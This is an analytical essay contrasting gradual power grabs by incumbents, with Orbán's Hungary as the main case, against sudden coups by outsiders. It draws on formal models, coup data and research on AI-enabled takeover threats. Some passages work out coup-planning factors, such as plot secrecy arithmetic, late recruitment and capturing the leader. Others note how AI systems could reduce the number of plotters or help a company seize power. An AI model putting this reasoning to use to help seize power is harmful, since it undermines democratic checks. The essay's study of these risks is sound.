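# Why those in office tend to take power gradually and outsiders suddenly, and what AI changes

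## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

The claim is that people who already hold a state's top office tend to expand their power gradually, because the office gives them lawful powers they can use against whatever restrains them. A president might spend several years filling the courts with allies and rewriting the electoral rules, with a vote or a decree behind each step. Outsiders lack those powers, so they usually have to take control in one sudden move. An army officer, for example, might send soldiers to the palace and the radio station before dawn and announce a new government that morning.

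The claim has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, position determines strategy, so incumbents always take power gradually and everyone else takes it suddenly. One clear exception is enough to refute this, and President Alberto Fujimori of Peru was one when he suspended the constitution outright in 1992. In the weak form, holding office makes the gradual route easier and safer than it would be for anyone else, but other circumstances can still tip the choice. Only a pattern of exceptions would count against the weak form, such as incumbents choosing sudden moves about as often as army officers do, or people without office regularly reaching the top by small lawful steps.

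Office-holders have more ways to take power than outsiders do. A president can do most of what a plotter can do, so a president who takes power gradually is choosing to, whereas a colonel may have no way to take it except suddenly.

### Incumbents, outsiders and legal levers

An incumbent is the person or group that lawfully holds the chief executive office of an institution. The institution is usually a state, but it can also be a company, which matters when the company develops AI. An outsider is anyone who does not hold that office, so a politician who wins an election remains an outsider until they take office.

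This use of "outsider" is wider than the everyday one, and it is most likely to confuse readers when applied to generals. Generals are outsiders in this sense, although in ordinary speech they are insiders, because they work for the state and command more force than almost anyone in the country. They lack legal levers, which are lawful powers that someone can use to weaken a check. A check is anything that limits what the executive can do. A general cannot nominate a judge, send a bill to parliament or declare an emergency, so a general who wants to weaken the courts has to start by breaking the law.

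Being an outsider is partly a matter of degree. Mamadou Dia, for example, was prime minister of Senegal when he led a failed coup attempt in 1962, and a prime minister serving under a president has some official powers, though not the president's.

A lever can be used for good or bad purposes. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016) points out that established democracies change their election and media laws all the time, which makes it hard to prove that a particular change has a bad purpose.

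An incremental strategy is to gain power through many steps, each too small or too lawful to provoke decisive resistance. An abrupt strategy is to try to gain control in one short move that openly breaks the rules.

### Coup, self-coup and executive aggrandizement

For "coup", a widely used definition comes from the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They compared how 14 earlier studies had used the word and settled on illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. Each part of that does some work:

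- **Target.** The chief executive's own position has to be at stake. Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over poor food rations were staging a mutiny. Argentina's military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign in 1959, but Frondizi stayed, so Powell and Thyne do not count that either.
- **Perpetrators.** They have to come from inside the state, whether in uniform or not. Foreigners may help, as the CIA did in Iran in 1953. The Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979 falls outside the definition because foreigners were the main actors.
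- **Tactics.** The attempt has to be illegal and visible, though nobody need die. Plots and rumours do not count, partly because governments have reasons to invent them.

Every coup-maker is therefore an outsider in the sense above, but many outsiders, such as guerrillas and mercenaries, cannot carry out a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian control of the state could fail, applies the same test to AI. Under that test, AI systems can contribute to a coup, but an event does not become a coup because AI systems acted together.

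None of Powell and Thyne's tests concerns speed. They count an attempt as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days (the Soviet plotters of 1991 held it for three), but that measures how long plotters keep power, not how quickly they take it. Other scholars include speed in their definitions of a coup. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum: A Coup at the Capitol?*, collect definitions going back to 1639. In one from 2003, the regime falls "suddenly"; in another, from 2019, the perpetrators take over in less than seven days. Any count of cases that uses these definitions will find that coups are sudden, because the definitions exclude slow seizures of power.

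In 1639 the French scholar Gabriel Naudé defined a coup d'état as a bold act by a prince who sets the ordinary law aside for the common good. People applied the term to Louis XIII's campaign against the Huguenots at La Rochelle. After the French Revolution they also began using it for acts against rulers, and most scholars now use it only for those.

A self-coup, or *autogolpe*, is a sudden, unlawful seizure of extra power by a leader already in office, which is close to the older meaning. Fujimori's move in 1992 is the standard example. Powell and Thyne dropped 52 such events from their list of candidate coups because the leader carried them out. Bermeo calls a self-coup an "executive coup" and describes it as an attempt to amass power "in one swift sweep".

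Bermeo calls the slow alternative "executive aggrandizement". Elected executives stay in office and weaken the checks on their power one by one through legal channels. For Bermeo, the defining feature is that each change is either put to some kind of vote or legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the voters. In one of the smaller cases, between 2006 and 2008, President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal curtailed the right to protest, tampered with the electoral calendar, changed legislative rules to hamper a possible rival and created a new upper house dominated by presidential appointees.

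The Carnegie Endowment (2025) still uses "executive aggrandizement" in much the same sense, for elected leaders who dismantle democracy step by step, and sees clear signs of the pattern in the United States during Donald Trump's second presidency. The term covers only leaders who won an election, so it excludes a dictator who spends ten years sidelining a ruling party's central committee, even though that dictator is also an incumbent following an incremental strategy.

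### Who acts, how fast, and how lawfully

The claim connects three separate facts about a power grab: who acts, how fast, and how lawfully. People conflate them because they go together in the famous cases, though not in less famous ones. In the famous cases, military officers seize power quickly and illegally, while elected strongmen take it slowly and mostly within the law.

| Who acts | Speed | Lawfulness | Example | Usual name |
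|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Sudden | Unlawful | Argentine officers, 1976 | Coup |
| Outsider | Slow | Unlawful | FMLN guerrillas, El Salvador, 1980s | Insurgency |
| Outsider | Sudden | Lawful on its face | Peru's Congress removes President Vizcarra, 2020 | Impeachment |
| Incumbent | Sudden | Unlawful | Fujimori, Peru, 1992 | Self-coup |
| Incumbent | Sudden | Arguably lawful | Vizcarra dissolves Congress, Peru, 2019 | None settled |
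| Incumbent | Slow | Mostly lawful | Wade, Senegal, 2006–2008 | Executive aggrandizement |

Guerrillas are a problem for the claim that outsiders act abruptly, because they hold no office, yet their wars can run for years. The claim fits officers who stage coups much better. Rebels and coup-makers both break the law openly from the start. Perhaps holding office mainly lets people take power lawfully, and the slowness follows from that.

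The table has no row for outsiders who gain control slowly and lawfully without first winning office. If the claim is right, there should be few of them, though a company that comes to dominate a country's economy could be one.

Some scholars classify these events by criteria other than speed. In the forum by Powell and colleagues, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba propose a grid based on whether an act removes an executive or keeps one in power, and on how constitutional it is. They suggest the type of perpetrator as a possible third criterion. One box of their grid holds both Nicolás Maduro's seven-year consolidation of power in Venezuela, from 2014 to 2021, and Martín Vizcarra's closing of the Peruvian Congress in 2019, which was a single act. The grid is a reasonable way to classify events by how much they violate democratic rules, but it hides the difference between gradual and sudden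 takeovers, which is what the claim is about.

In ordinary usage, by contrast, people seem to use the word "coup" when something dramatic happens to a government, legal or not, and seldom when the change is slow. Smith and Borba looked at when Google searches for "coup" or *golpe de estado* peaked in the United States and 18 Latin American countries. The peaks matched military interventions, but also impeachments, street protests and a police mutiny. Most of the milestones in the gradual takeover of the Venezuelan state under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro produced no peak. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because searches peak in response to news, and a slow process rarely makes news on any one day.

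### Speed is not intent

Writers also conflate speed with intent. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that companies run internally, first considers that someone could turn such systems against an elected government "either gradually" or through a coup. It then divides the danger into an unintentional kind, in which governments drift into dependence on a company, and an intentional kind, which it ties to coups. Neither kind covers a takeover that is both gradual and deliberate, such as a president packing the courts over eight years.

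In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar thinks that whether someone is deliberately trying to concentrate power, or it becomes concentrated without anyone planning it, matters more than whether the change is sudden or gradual. In one of Hadshar's examples, a group of politicians follows a ten-year plan to slide into dictatorship, which is slow but entirely deliberate. In another, AI systems with extreme powers of persuasion arrive before anyone has built defences against them, and competing developers fail to agree to hold them back. Power becomes concentrated within a few months, though nobody intended it. Hadshar concedes that intent and speed are correlated, and offers the distinction as a rough working idea.

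The intentions of incumbents are often unclear. Bermeo argues that many leaders who weaken checks are acting defensively. Hostile media, street protests and the decisions of legislators and judges had driven each of Rafael Correa's three elected predecessors in Ecuador from office early, and Bermeo regards Correa's measures against such institutions as a predictable reaction. A leader who removes checks one at a time, each because it had recently posed a threat, may end up in about the same position as one who follows a ten-year plan. "Strategy" in the claim therefore has to be read loosely, as a pattern of steps, because evidence of a master plan will often be missing.

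### Davidson's two kinds of coup

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute who studies how people could use AI to seize power, draws a contrast close to the claim. In the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he divides coups into two main types, though he notes that other scholars divide them differently. One is the military coup, in which a senior general orders battalions to seize important buildings, declares victory over the radio and waits for everyone to notice that nobody is resisting. Davidson calls this change of power abrupt and illegal.

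In what Davidson calls an executive coup, the head of state begins with real legitimacy and under many constraints. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and makes legal changes that move power into the executive branch. At some point observers may agree that the old legal order has gone, but the date is fuzzy. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades from the mid-twentieth century and widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. (Davidson adds a third and more speculative type, a coup by an AI company.)

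The term "executive coup" has different meanings in different sources. Bermeo uses it only for a sudden power grab, as in Peru in 1992, and calls a slow decline like Venezuela's "executive aggrandizement." Davidson uses "executive coup" for both, though he answers "Yes, exactly" when the host, Daniel Filan, asks whether it is the same thing as a self-coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, uses "backsliding" for the process in which a head of state works within the system to remove checks, and "executive coup" for where that process leads in extreme cases. In its example, a leader builds up power through elections, lawsuits and emergency powers and only then dissolves the legislature, so a gradual strategy ends in an abrupt act.

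The loose usage does little harm in a warning about AI, since either route ends with one person in control. It does more harm in a test of whether incumbents really do go slowly, because grouping all power grabs by sitting leaders together and calling them gradual hides the fact that Fujimori's is a counterexample.

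## How does holding office make gradual expansion possible?

Using one legal power often makes the next easier to use. For instance, a leader who has filled the constitutional court with allies can pass an election law that the old court would have struck down.

Hungary under Viktor Orbán is a clear example. In April 2010, Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won about 53 percent of the vote but 68 percent of the seats, because the electoral system favoured the largest party. A two-thirds majority in Hungary's single-chamber parliament can change the constitution, so an ordinary election victory gave one party almost every legal power. Orbán then governed for 16 years, until he lost in a landslide in April 2026.

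### The levers

Politicians in office use appointments mainly to weaken courts and watchdog bodies. The law often makes them responsible for filling vacancies, so choosing an ally breaks no rule. In Hungary, Fidesz also changed the nomination rules and created vacancies. In 2010 it ended the requirement that several parties in parliament agree on nominees to the Constitutional Court, so the governing side could choose alone. In 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. It also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against that change in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the senior posts.

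Even a ceremonial post can matter. Hungary's president can send bills to the Constitutional Court for review, but can also lawfully sign every bill without doing so. According to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026), Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, accused President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán-era appointee, of failing to stand in the way of antidemocratic measures.

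Ordinary laws can weaken elections, the press and civil society groups. In *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, the introduction to a volume of 15 country studies, Riedl, McCoy and colleagues point out that early changes may concern dull matters such as party bylaws or parliamentary procedure. Leaders also like omnibus bills, which mix harmful clauses with harmless or popular ones. Fidesz's election law of 2011 cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, which was easy to defend as saving money. It also redrew the districts and abolished the second round of voting, in which a divided opposition could have united behind one candidate. In 2014 the party's vote fell to about 45 percent, but it still won two-thirds of the seats.

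Control of the budget lets a government weaken those who depend on public money, such as local governments, opposition parties and newspapers that carry state advertising. Every government has to decide how to distribute public money, and no newspaper has a legal right to a ministry's advertisements. Orbán's government steered its advertising towards friendly outlets. In 2020, about six months after the opposition won Budapest's city hall, the government diverted local governments' vehicle tax revenue to a pandemic fund and halved state funding for political parties. Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost funding too, but as the governing party it had other ways to reach voters.

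Fidesz had already protected many such decisions from the courts. In 2010, after the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took away most of the court's power to review budget and tax laws. A constitutional amendment of July 2026 restores that power (New Vision, *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal*, 2026).

A government can enforce valid laws selectively, applying them mainly to its opponents. Tax offices, regulators and prosecutors can all do this, and it weakens opposition parties, the press and civil society. Each fine may be correct on its own, and the abuse becomes visible only when someone compares it with the cases that officials ignored. Before the 2018 election, Hungary's State Audit Office imposed heavy penalties on Jobbik, then the largest opposition party, for buying billboard space below the market price. Orbán's government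 later set up a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate foreign influence, and his opponents regarded the office as a tool for intimidating critics. Governments can also use old laws this way. Riedl and colleagues note that Narendra Modi's party in India regularly used a 1985 anti-defection law, and that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party in Turkey applied to its critics the same restrictive policies that earlier governments had used against Islamists and Kurds.

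Emergency powers weaken the legislature by letting the executive rule by decree. They look lawful because constitutions provide for them, and the emergency is often real. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament ended that arrangement in June, but the government kept using decree powers under later states of emergency, which it justified from 2022 by the war in Ukraine. This is a little odd, since Hungary's leader already had the support of two-thirds of parliament. Riedl and colleagues found the same pattern in Nicaragua and Venezuela, where leaders sought decree powers although their parties dominated the legislature. Perhaps leaders want these powers because a decree needs no debate.

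Constitutional change is the strongest tool, because it alters what counts as lawful and can affect any remaining check. In April 2011 Fidesz adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, with its own votes and without a referendum. The government defended this by pointing out that the old constitution allowed it. The new text also required a two-thirds majority to change laws on a long list of subjects, which would have protected much of Fidesz's work from a later government with only a simple majority. The amendment of July 2026 shortens that list.

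### Three routes

Few leaders start with as much as Orbán had. Riedl and colleagues describe three routes to executive aggrandizement and argue that which one a leader takes depends on the strength of the leader's party and how much popular support the leader can draw on.

In legislative capture, a disciplined party or coalition passes whatever the executive needs. This happened in Hungary, India, Turkey, Serbia, Moldova and Poland. Legislative capture is hard to resist because parliament is still a representative body with opposition members, and people disagree for a long time about whether democracy is in danger. It also removes the legislature as a check from the start and usually makes it possible to capture the courts next.

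A popular leader without a majority in parliament can try a plebiscitary override, using referendums to go around the legislature. When Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998, his party and its allies held about a third of the seats in congress. Rafael Correa's party in Ecuador held none. Both presidents got voters to approve the election of an assembly to write a new constitution. They won supermajorities in the assembly, which then took over lawmaking from the elected legislature. New elections gave each president a strong majority. Neither country's existing constitution provided for such an assembly, so both presidents needed their supreme courts to agree. Both courts did, though a refusal at that stage might have stopped the presidents.

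In an executive power grab, the leader has neither the seats nor the votes and bypasses other institutions. The grab can be sudden, as in Tunisia's 2021 self-coup, or gradual, through loyalist appointments, growing use of decrees and harassment by regulators. It looks the least lawful of the three routes, and Riedl and colleagues think it is likely to succeed only where the opposition and the institutions are weak. Jair Bolsonaro tried a version of it in Brazil without a majority in congress. Brazil's electoral authorities belong to the judiciary, beyond the president's control, and Bolsonaro lost office after one term.

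Leaders often combine the routes. Chávez used referendums to win a legislative majority and then governed through it. The editors chose their 15 cases to illustrate different routes and outcomes, so the cases cannot show how common each route is. They fit the idea that having legal means of expanding power matters, since Bolsonaro, who lacked several of them, expanded his power less than Orbán did.

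### Why others let each step pass

A gradual takeover works only if judges, legislators and voters keep allowing each step, and it is not obvious why they would. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, fit ten mathematical models of the problem into one framework with three players: an incumbent, a "restrainer" such as a court or an opposition party, and the electorate. The incumbent proposes a change that weakens democracy. If the restrainer does nothing, the change goes through. Opposing the change leaves the restrainer worse off by *c* and blocks it with probability *q*.

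Suppose the change would do a restrainer an amount of harm *H*. If she considers only the current step, she will oppose it when *q* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *q* is her chance of blocking the step and *c* is what she loses by opposing it. This means she opposes only when *H* is greater than *c*/*q*. If she would lose 2 units by opposing and succeeds half the time, she lets through anything that does her less than 4 units of harm. If that step then halves her chance of blocking the next one, her limit rises to 8 units, and the incumbent can take a step twice as large unopposed.

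People who can restrain an officeholder would resist sooner if they looked further ahead, because the first step makes the later ones possible. Several of the models include reasons why this may not happen.

One reason a restrainer might accept an expansion of the incumbent's authority is that she may want a stronger executive some day. In a model by Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023), the restrainer disagrees with the incumbent in normal times but would agree in an emergency, so she accepts a limited expansion. When the incumbent later asks for more, refusing returns policy only to the limit she last accepted, not to the original position, which makes refusing less worthwhile.

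Voters may also be unable to tell what sort of leader they have. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2021) model an incumbent who is either an "ideologue", who wants new powers only to carry out a radical policy, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants power for its own sake. Voters will accept institutional reform up to a limit, which is higher when they think closet autocrats are rare and when they want big policy changes themselves. In one outcome of the model, both types propose the largest reform voters will accept, so voters learn nothing from the proposal about which type they face. Voters who care a great deal about democracy can then re-elect an autocrat and regret it. Grillo and colleagues infer that, other things being equal, established democracies are more exposed to this danger because their citizens hardly suspect their leaders of such aims.

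In Luo and Przeworski's (2023) model, as Grillo and colleagues present it, voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader with a better one later. The probability that the incumbent stays in office after voters turn against him, φ, starts at zero. Each time he tilts the rules, φ moves to a random value between its present level and 1, so his advantage never shrinks. In each period he faces a challenger, who shares the voters' preferences with probability γ and is otherwise an extremist whom voters like less than the incumbent. When the challenger is an extremist, removing the incumbent gives voters worse policy now, but keeping him reduces their ability to remove him when a better challenger comes along.

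The model has two paths to backsliding. A popular incumbent tilts the rules repeatedly, and voters keep supporting him because they doubt they will find anyone better. An unpopular incumbent tilts the rules because nothing else will keep him in office, even though he knows voters will turn against him for it. Voters can deter manipulation only between these extremes, when they like the incumbent little enough to punish him and good challengers are rare enough that he can hope to survive by behaving well.

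Rival parties can also restrain each other. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2022) model two parties that alternate in office and leave the rules alone because each expects the other to retaliate. This restraint lasts only while both have a modest and roughly equal ability to tilt elections. Fidesz had a two-thirds majority in 2010 and its opponents had no comparable power, so on this account little deterred it from changing the rules.

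Some evidence suggests that voters punish a step that is blatant enough. In 2019 the opposition narrowly won the mayoral election in Istanbul, and Turkey's ruling party secured a rerun on the pretext of irregularities. In the rerun, with the same candidates and electorate, the opposition's margin grew from about 13,000 votes to about 800,000. Svolik (2021), whose study Grillo and colleagues describe, attributes the swing more to changes in who turned out than to ruling-party voters switching sides.

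There is less evidence on courts and legislatures than on voters, whom researchers have mostly studied through survey experiments. Of the 37 empirical papers that Grillo and colleagues classify, only ten are about restraint by other elites, and three of those are purely about the expansion of executive power. The reasons given for why a judge or a legislator lets a step pass are plausible, but they have hardly been tested.

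### An example with five steps

Suppose a leader plans five steps, and each carries some risk that opponents will respond by removing the leader from office. If the risks, in this invented example, are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent, the chance of completing all five steps is about 73 percent (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.96 × 0.98). If the risk stays at 10 percent for each step, the chance is about 59 percent (0.90⁵).

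The 14-percentage-point gain comes entirely from each step weakening those who might resist the next. Dividing a power grab into small steps does not help by itself, because a leader who takes a 10 percent risk five times will fail about two times in five. If the steps alarm opponents faster than they weaken them, and the risks rise from 10 to 12, 14, 16 and 18 percent, the chance of completing all five steps drops to 47 percent.

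In the version with falling risks, the leader has a 27 percent chance of being removed at some point, and 17 of those 27 percentage points come from the first two steps. Opponents are therefore most able to stop a gradual takeover during these steps, when they have the least evidence that one is happening.

Going slowly also makes it safer to stop partway, which the example doesn't show. A leader who loses nerve after the third step keeps the power gained in the first three, while an officer who gives up halfway through a coup may well go to prison.

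### The opponents' dilemma

When an officeholder expands their power lawfully, opponents have to decide whether it is a power grab. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, call this "regime uncertainty" and think it splits the people who would defend democracy. Alarmists see an imminent threat and want extraordinary measures, such as general strikes or election boycotts. Cautioners see some violations but think normal opposition is enough. Strategic alarmists agree with the alarmists about the threat but avoid the most disruptive methods because they doubt the public will follow.

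The people who raise the alarm also usually want the leader's job. In a model by Miller (2021), opposition politicians are tempted to "cry wolf" because they take office if the public throws the incumbent out. The temptation is stronger when voters are very ready to mobilise. The incumbent expects alarms even when behaving well, and so has less reason to behave well.

In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk compare how oppositions responded to backsliding in Venezuela, Turkey, Thailand, Ecuador and Bolivia. They call a response moderate if it aims to block or limit a particular measure, and radical if it aims to remove the leader before the next election, whether through a coup, a boycott or a friendly court. In all five countries, opponents began fairly moderately, partly because the next election was not far off. In Venezuela, Turkey and Thailand, they became more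 radical after losing a second time, and democracy broke down in all three.

In Turkey, Erdoğan's party won 47 percent of the vote in 2007 and then moved to lift the ban on headscarves in universities. The chief prosecutor asked the constitutional court to ban the party, and the court narrowly declined. In 2010, amid rumours of another case, the party held a referendum on constitutional amendments, some of which gave it more control over the judiciary. Many liberals voted in favour, and Cleary and Öztürk doubt that Erdoğan could have built such a broad coalition if the courts had not seemed to overstep. The attempted military coup of July 2016 helped him far more. His approval rose to 68 percent, the government expelled about 100,000 people from public service, and within a year voters had narrowly approved a presidential system built around him.

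In Ecuador, Correa also took control of courts and restricted the press, but the opposition there sued, marched against particular policies and kept contesting elections. When a crowd at one rally chanted for Correa to go, Jaime Nebot, the mayor of Guayaquil, told them they would have to vote him out. Correa decided not to run in 2017, and his successor restored term limits.

Cleary and Öztürk describe their tests as preliminary. The tests cover only five cases, and cause may run the other way. Opponents may turn radical because the leader is more dangerous, in which case democracy would have been in worse trouble whatever the opponents did. Cleary and Öztürk concede that Erdoğan's party might have gone after the judiciary without the court case. They also grant that Ecuador's opposition was moderate partly because it was weak, and an economic downturn hurt Correa as well.

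Bolivia fits least well. Its opposition stayed mostly moderate from 2009 to 2018 and defeated a 2016 referendum on abolishing term limits, but the constitutional court let Evo Morales run again anyway. Violent protests followed a disputed election in 2019, and Morales resigned when the military suggested it. In 2020, Cleary and Öztürk expected autocracy to follow, but Bolivia held an election that October and Morales's party won.

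Turkey's 2010 referendum also illustrates the risk of responding cautiously. According to Somer and McCoy, the package contained 26 amendments, most of them uncontroversial, and many democrats supported it under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". They judged the amendments one at a time and accepted the ones that opened the judiciary to loyalists. So one study treats the vote as a result of opponents going too far, and the other as a result of their not being worried enough. Both could be true, and together they suggest why the dilemma is so hard to escape. Still, both explanations benefit from hindsight that voters in 2010 didn't have.

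### Hungary since April 2026

Orbán's opponents mostly tried to remove him through elections, and lost in 2014, 2018 and 2022. In April 2026 Magyar's new centre-right party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority of its own. Opponents can still win this way after legislative capture, because a leader who claims authority from parliament and the voters has to keep holding elections. The electoral system, designed to turn Fidesz's votes into oversized majorities, probably did the same for Tisza once it became the largest party.

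Hungary's new government gained the powers of office in May and then used them to remove many of Orbán's appointees, suspend the news service of public television and radio, and close the Sovereignty Protection Office. In June it moved to limit prime ministers to eight years in office, counting Orbán's past terms, according to Bayer's *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* (2026). In July parliament voted 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting, for an amendment allowing it to remove President Sulyok if he refused to sign. Sulyok said he had no choice but to approve it and stepped down, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026).

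Fidesz predictably called the draft constitutional amendment to remove Hungary's president an unprecedented assault on the democratic order, but Daily Maverick's *Hungary rights groups criticise legislation to oust president* (2026) reports that two Hungarian rights groups also objected to it. A government that removes a president by rewriting the constitution is using the same power Fidesz used, and it can say, as Fidesz did, that it has the votes.

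One test of each change is whether it weakens or strengthens the checks on the government that makes it. Restoring the Constitutional Court's power over tax and budget laws strengthens those checks, and the eight-year limit will bind Magyar too. Replacing the president removes someone who could have delayed the government's bills. The amendment also makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, which could strengthen or weaken those checks, depending on which judges leave and how parliament replaces them.

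In December the government published a draft law on how to write a new constitution. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) reports that the plan includes a 40-member body with seats for the opposition, civil society groups and universities. The political scientist Gábor Török sees self-restraint in the proposal, but points out that the body will have no power to decide anything and that the government will write the final text.

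## Why do people without office usually have to act fast?

A colonel who wants to run the country has none of the legal powers that Orbán used after 2010, or that Magyar has used since May. Three things push people in that position to act suddenly. They have no lawful halfway point, their plans get harder to keep secret over time, and nobody can take over a presidency in parts. The lack of a lawful halfway point matters less on its own than it first seems to.

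### No lawful halfway point

An officeholder usually starts with a lawful act that has some effect by itself, such as putting an ally on a court. A plotter starts by asking somebody to join, which in most countries is already a serious crime, even if no coup is ever attempted. Under US law, people who conspire to overthrow the government by force can get up to 20 years in prison. In June 2023, Russian authorities opened a criminal case against Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, for inciting armed rebellion. His men had not yet seized anything, according to The National Interest's *Why Prigozhin Blinked*.

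A plotter who needs nine officers and has recruited three therefore has no more power than before, but could already go to prison.

Illegality alone doesn't make anyone hurry, though. Embezzlers can break the law for years if nobody discovers it, so this reason depends heavily on the risk of exposure.

Outsiders can also do a lot of groundwork lawfully. Officers can win promotion, make friends and learn which colleagues are unhappy, and a rich person can buy a newspaper. Prigozhin spent months insulting the defence minister on social media. But no lawful step gives outsiders any of the authority of office except winning an election, which would make them incumbents.

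### Keeping the secret

Suppose *n* people know about a plot, and each has a chance *q* of giving it away in any month, by confessing, boasting or leaving a document on a desk. For the plot to stay secret, each person must avoid giving it away every month, so the chance that it stays secret for *t* months is (1 − *q*)ⁿᵗ. With ten people and a monthly risk of 1 percent each, the chance is 82 percent after two months (0.99²⁰) and 30 percent after twelve (0.99¹²⁰).

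If each plotter has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot each month, the total risk depends only on the number of plotters multiplied by the number of months. Ten people plotting for a year run the same risk as 120 people plotting for a month. The chance that the plot stays secret falls below half after about 69 person-months. Ten plotters reach that point in just under seven months, fifty in about six weeks and a thousand in two days.

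Plotters therefore do best to tell most participants late and act soon afterwards. If ten people plan for two months and tell 500 soldiers on the last day, the chance that the plot stays secret is about 69 percent. If the soldiers know for the whole two months, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. A small group can still plan for quite a long time, so a coup that looks sudden from outside may have taken months to prepare.

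The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that each person's chance of leaking is independent of the others'. Members of the same plot tend to have similar risks, because the same people recruited them and the same police are looking for them. Suppose half of all plots consist of people who never talk, and the other half of people who each have a 2 percent monthly risk of leaking. The average risk is still 1 percent, but a ten-person plot now has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year, rather than 30 percent. A plot that has already lasted six months is also more likely to be one of the silent ones, so waiting another month is less risky than the formula implies.

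The formula also assumes that the risk is the same for every person and every month, that the number of plotters, *n*, stays fixed, and that a single leak ends the plot. AI systems that did some of the plotters' work would lower *n*. The formula leaves out the chance that the police discover the plot without a leak, which would be another reason to hurry.

The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the one published set of estimates is far lower. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used almost the same model to test ideas such as a faked moon landing. He estimated leak rates from three real scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 11 percent a year, more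 than 450 times Grimes's highest estimate. At his highest estimate, ten plotters would have a 99.8 percent chance of keeping their secret for a year and would have little reason to rush.

Grimes deliberately chose numbers that make secrets look easy to keep. For PRISM, he assumed that all 30,000 NSA staff knew about it. For the FBI's hair comparison scandal, he counted about 500 people, although only 28 analysts worked on the comparisons. Using 28 instead raises the estimated chance that any one person exposes the secret to about 0.4 percent a year, which is still low.

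A bigger difference, I would guess, is in the incentives.

Staff at the FBI and the security agency kept quiet with their employer's backing, whereas a coup plotter can often earn a reward or a pardon by informing on the others. Coup plots therefore probably leak much faster than the scandals Grimes studied, but his figures can't be used to estimate how much faster.

Records of coups show that many plots fail before they become attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global register, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 281, or about 24 percent, were conspiracies that never became attempts, which the Cline Center has described as "thwarted conspiracies". The true share is uncertain because the register misses plots that ended unnoticed, and governments sometimes invent plots. The totals also don't show whether slower plots failed more often.

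A sitting president mostly avoids this problem. As Davidson told Filan, a president carrying out an executive coup does everything openly and claims a legitimate reason for each move.

### An office that nobody can take in parts

As prime minister, Orbán could take over the courts in one year and rewrite the election law in the next. An outsider cannot take the presidency in stages, because as long as the president is free and in office, soldiers and civil servants have someone else whose orders they can lawfully follow.

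*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, about half of which succeeded. With other factors held constant, plotters who captured the leader had about an 84 percent chance of success, compared with about 25 percent for those who didn't. Part of that gap may be because well-organised plots are better at capturing the leader and at everything else. A presidential guard, which can hold attackers off for a few hours, reduced the chance of capture from 56 to 28 percent.

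In Saigon in November 1960, rebel officers seized the broadcasting stations, occupied the army's headquarters and closed the airport. But President Ngo Dinh Diem's guard kept them out of the palace, and his aides called in two infantry divisions from outside the city. The rebels lost, although they had taken most of what they wanted. In 1975, President Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had a loyal militia of 30,000 but no such guard. Junior officers with two battalions killed him at home within hours, and his forces in the capital surrendered.

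Speed also affects people outside the plot. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains coups largely by what soldiers expect each other to do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. A quick, visible success makes the plotters look like the winners, so even units that prefer the old government may stand aside. Delay gives loyal soldiers time to find out that they are the majority. Davidson says a tenth of the army can be enough if the loyal majority don't know this.

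If the plotters fail, the incumbent can use the powers of the office against them, as Erdoğan did after the failed coup of July 2016. The political scientist Joan Timoneda and his co-authors argue that failed coups in autocracies help leaders concentrate power faster. Muammar Gaddafi, for example, took over Libya in 1969 with a council of 12 officers. After a failed coup in 1975, he put members of his tribe, and later his family, in sensitive security posts, and he formally abolished the council in 1977.

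But outsiders can sometimes gain influence a piece at a time. In 1959, Argentina's military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet, changing the government without taking the presidency. The argument that an office can only be taken whole applies less well to power over the person who holds it.

### What officers and private actors start with

Military officers begin with armed people, a lawful reason to move them and knowledge of how the government defends itself. They can also keep their plans secret more easily. A general can order a battalion into the capital without telling it why, so most of the soldiers don't count towards *n* until the last moment.

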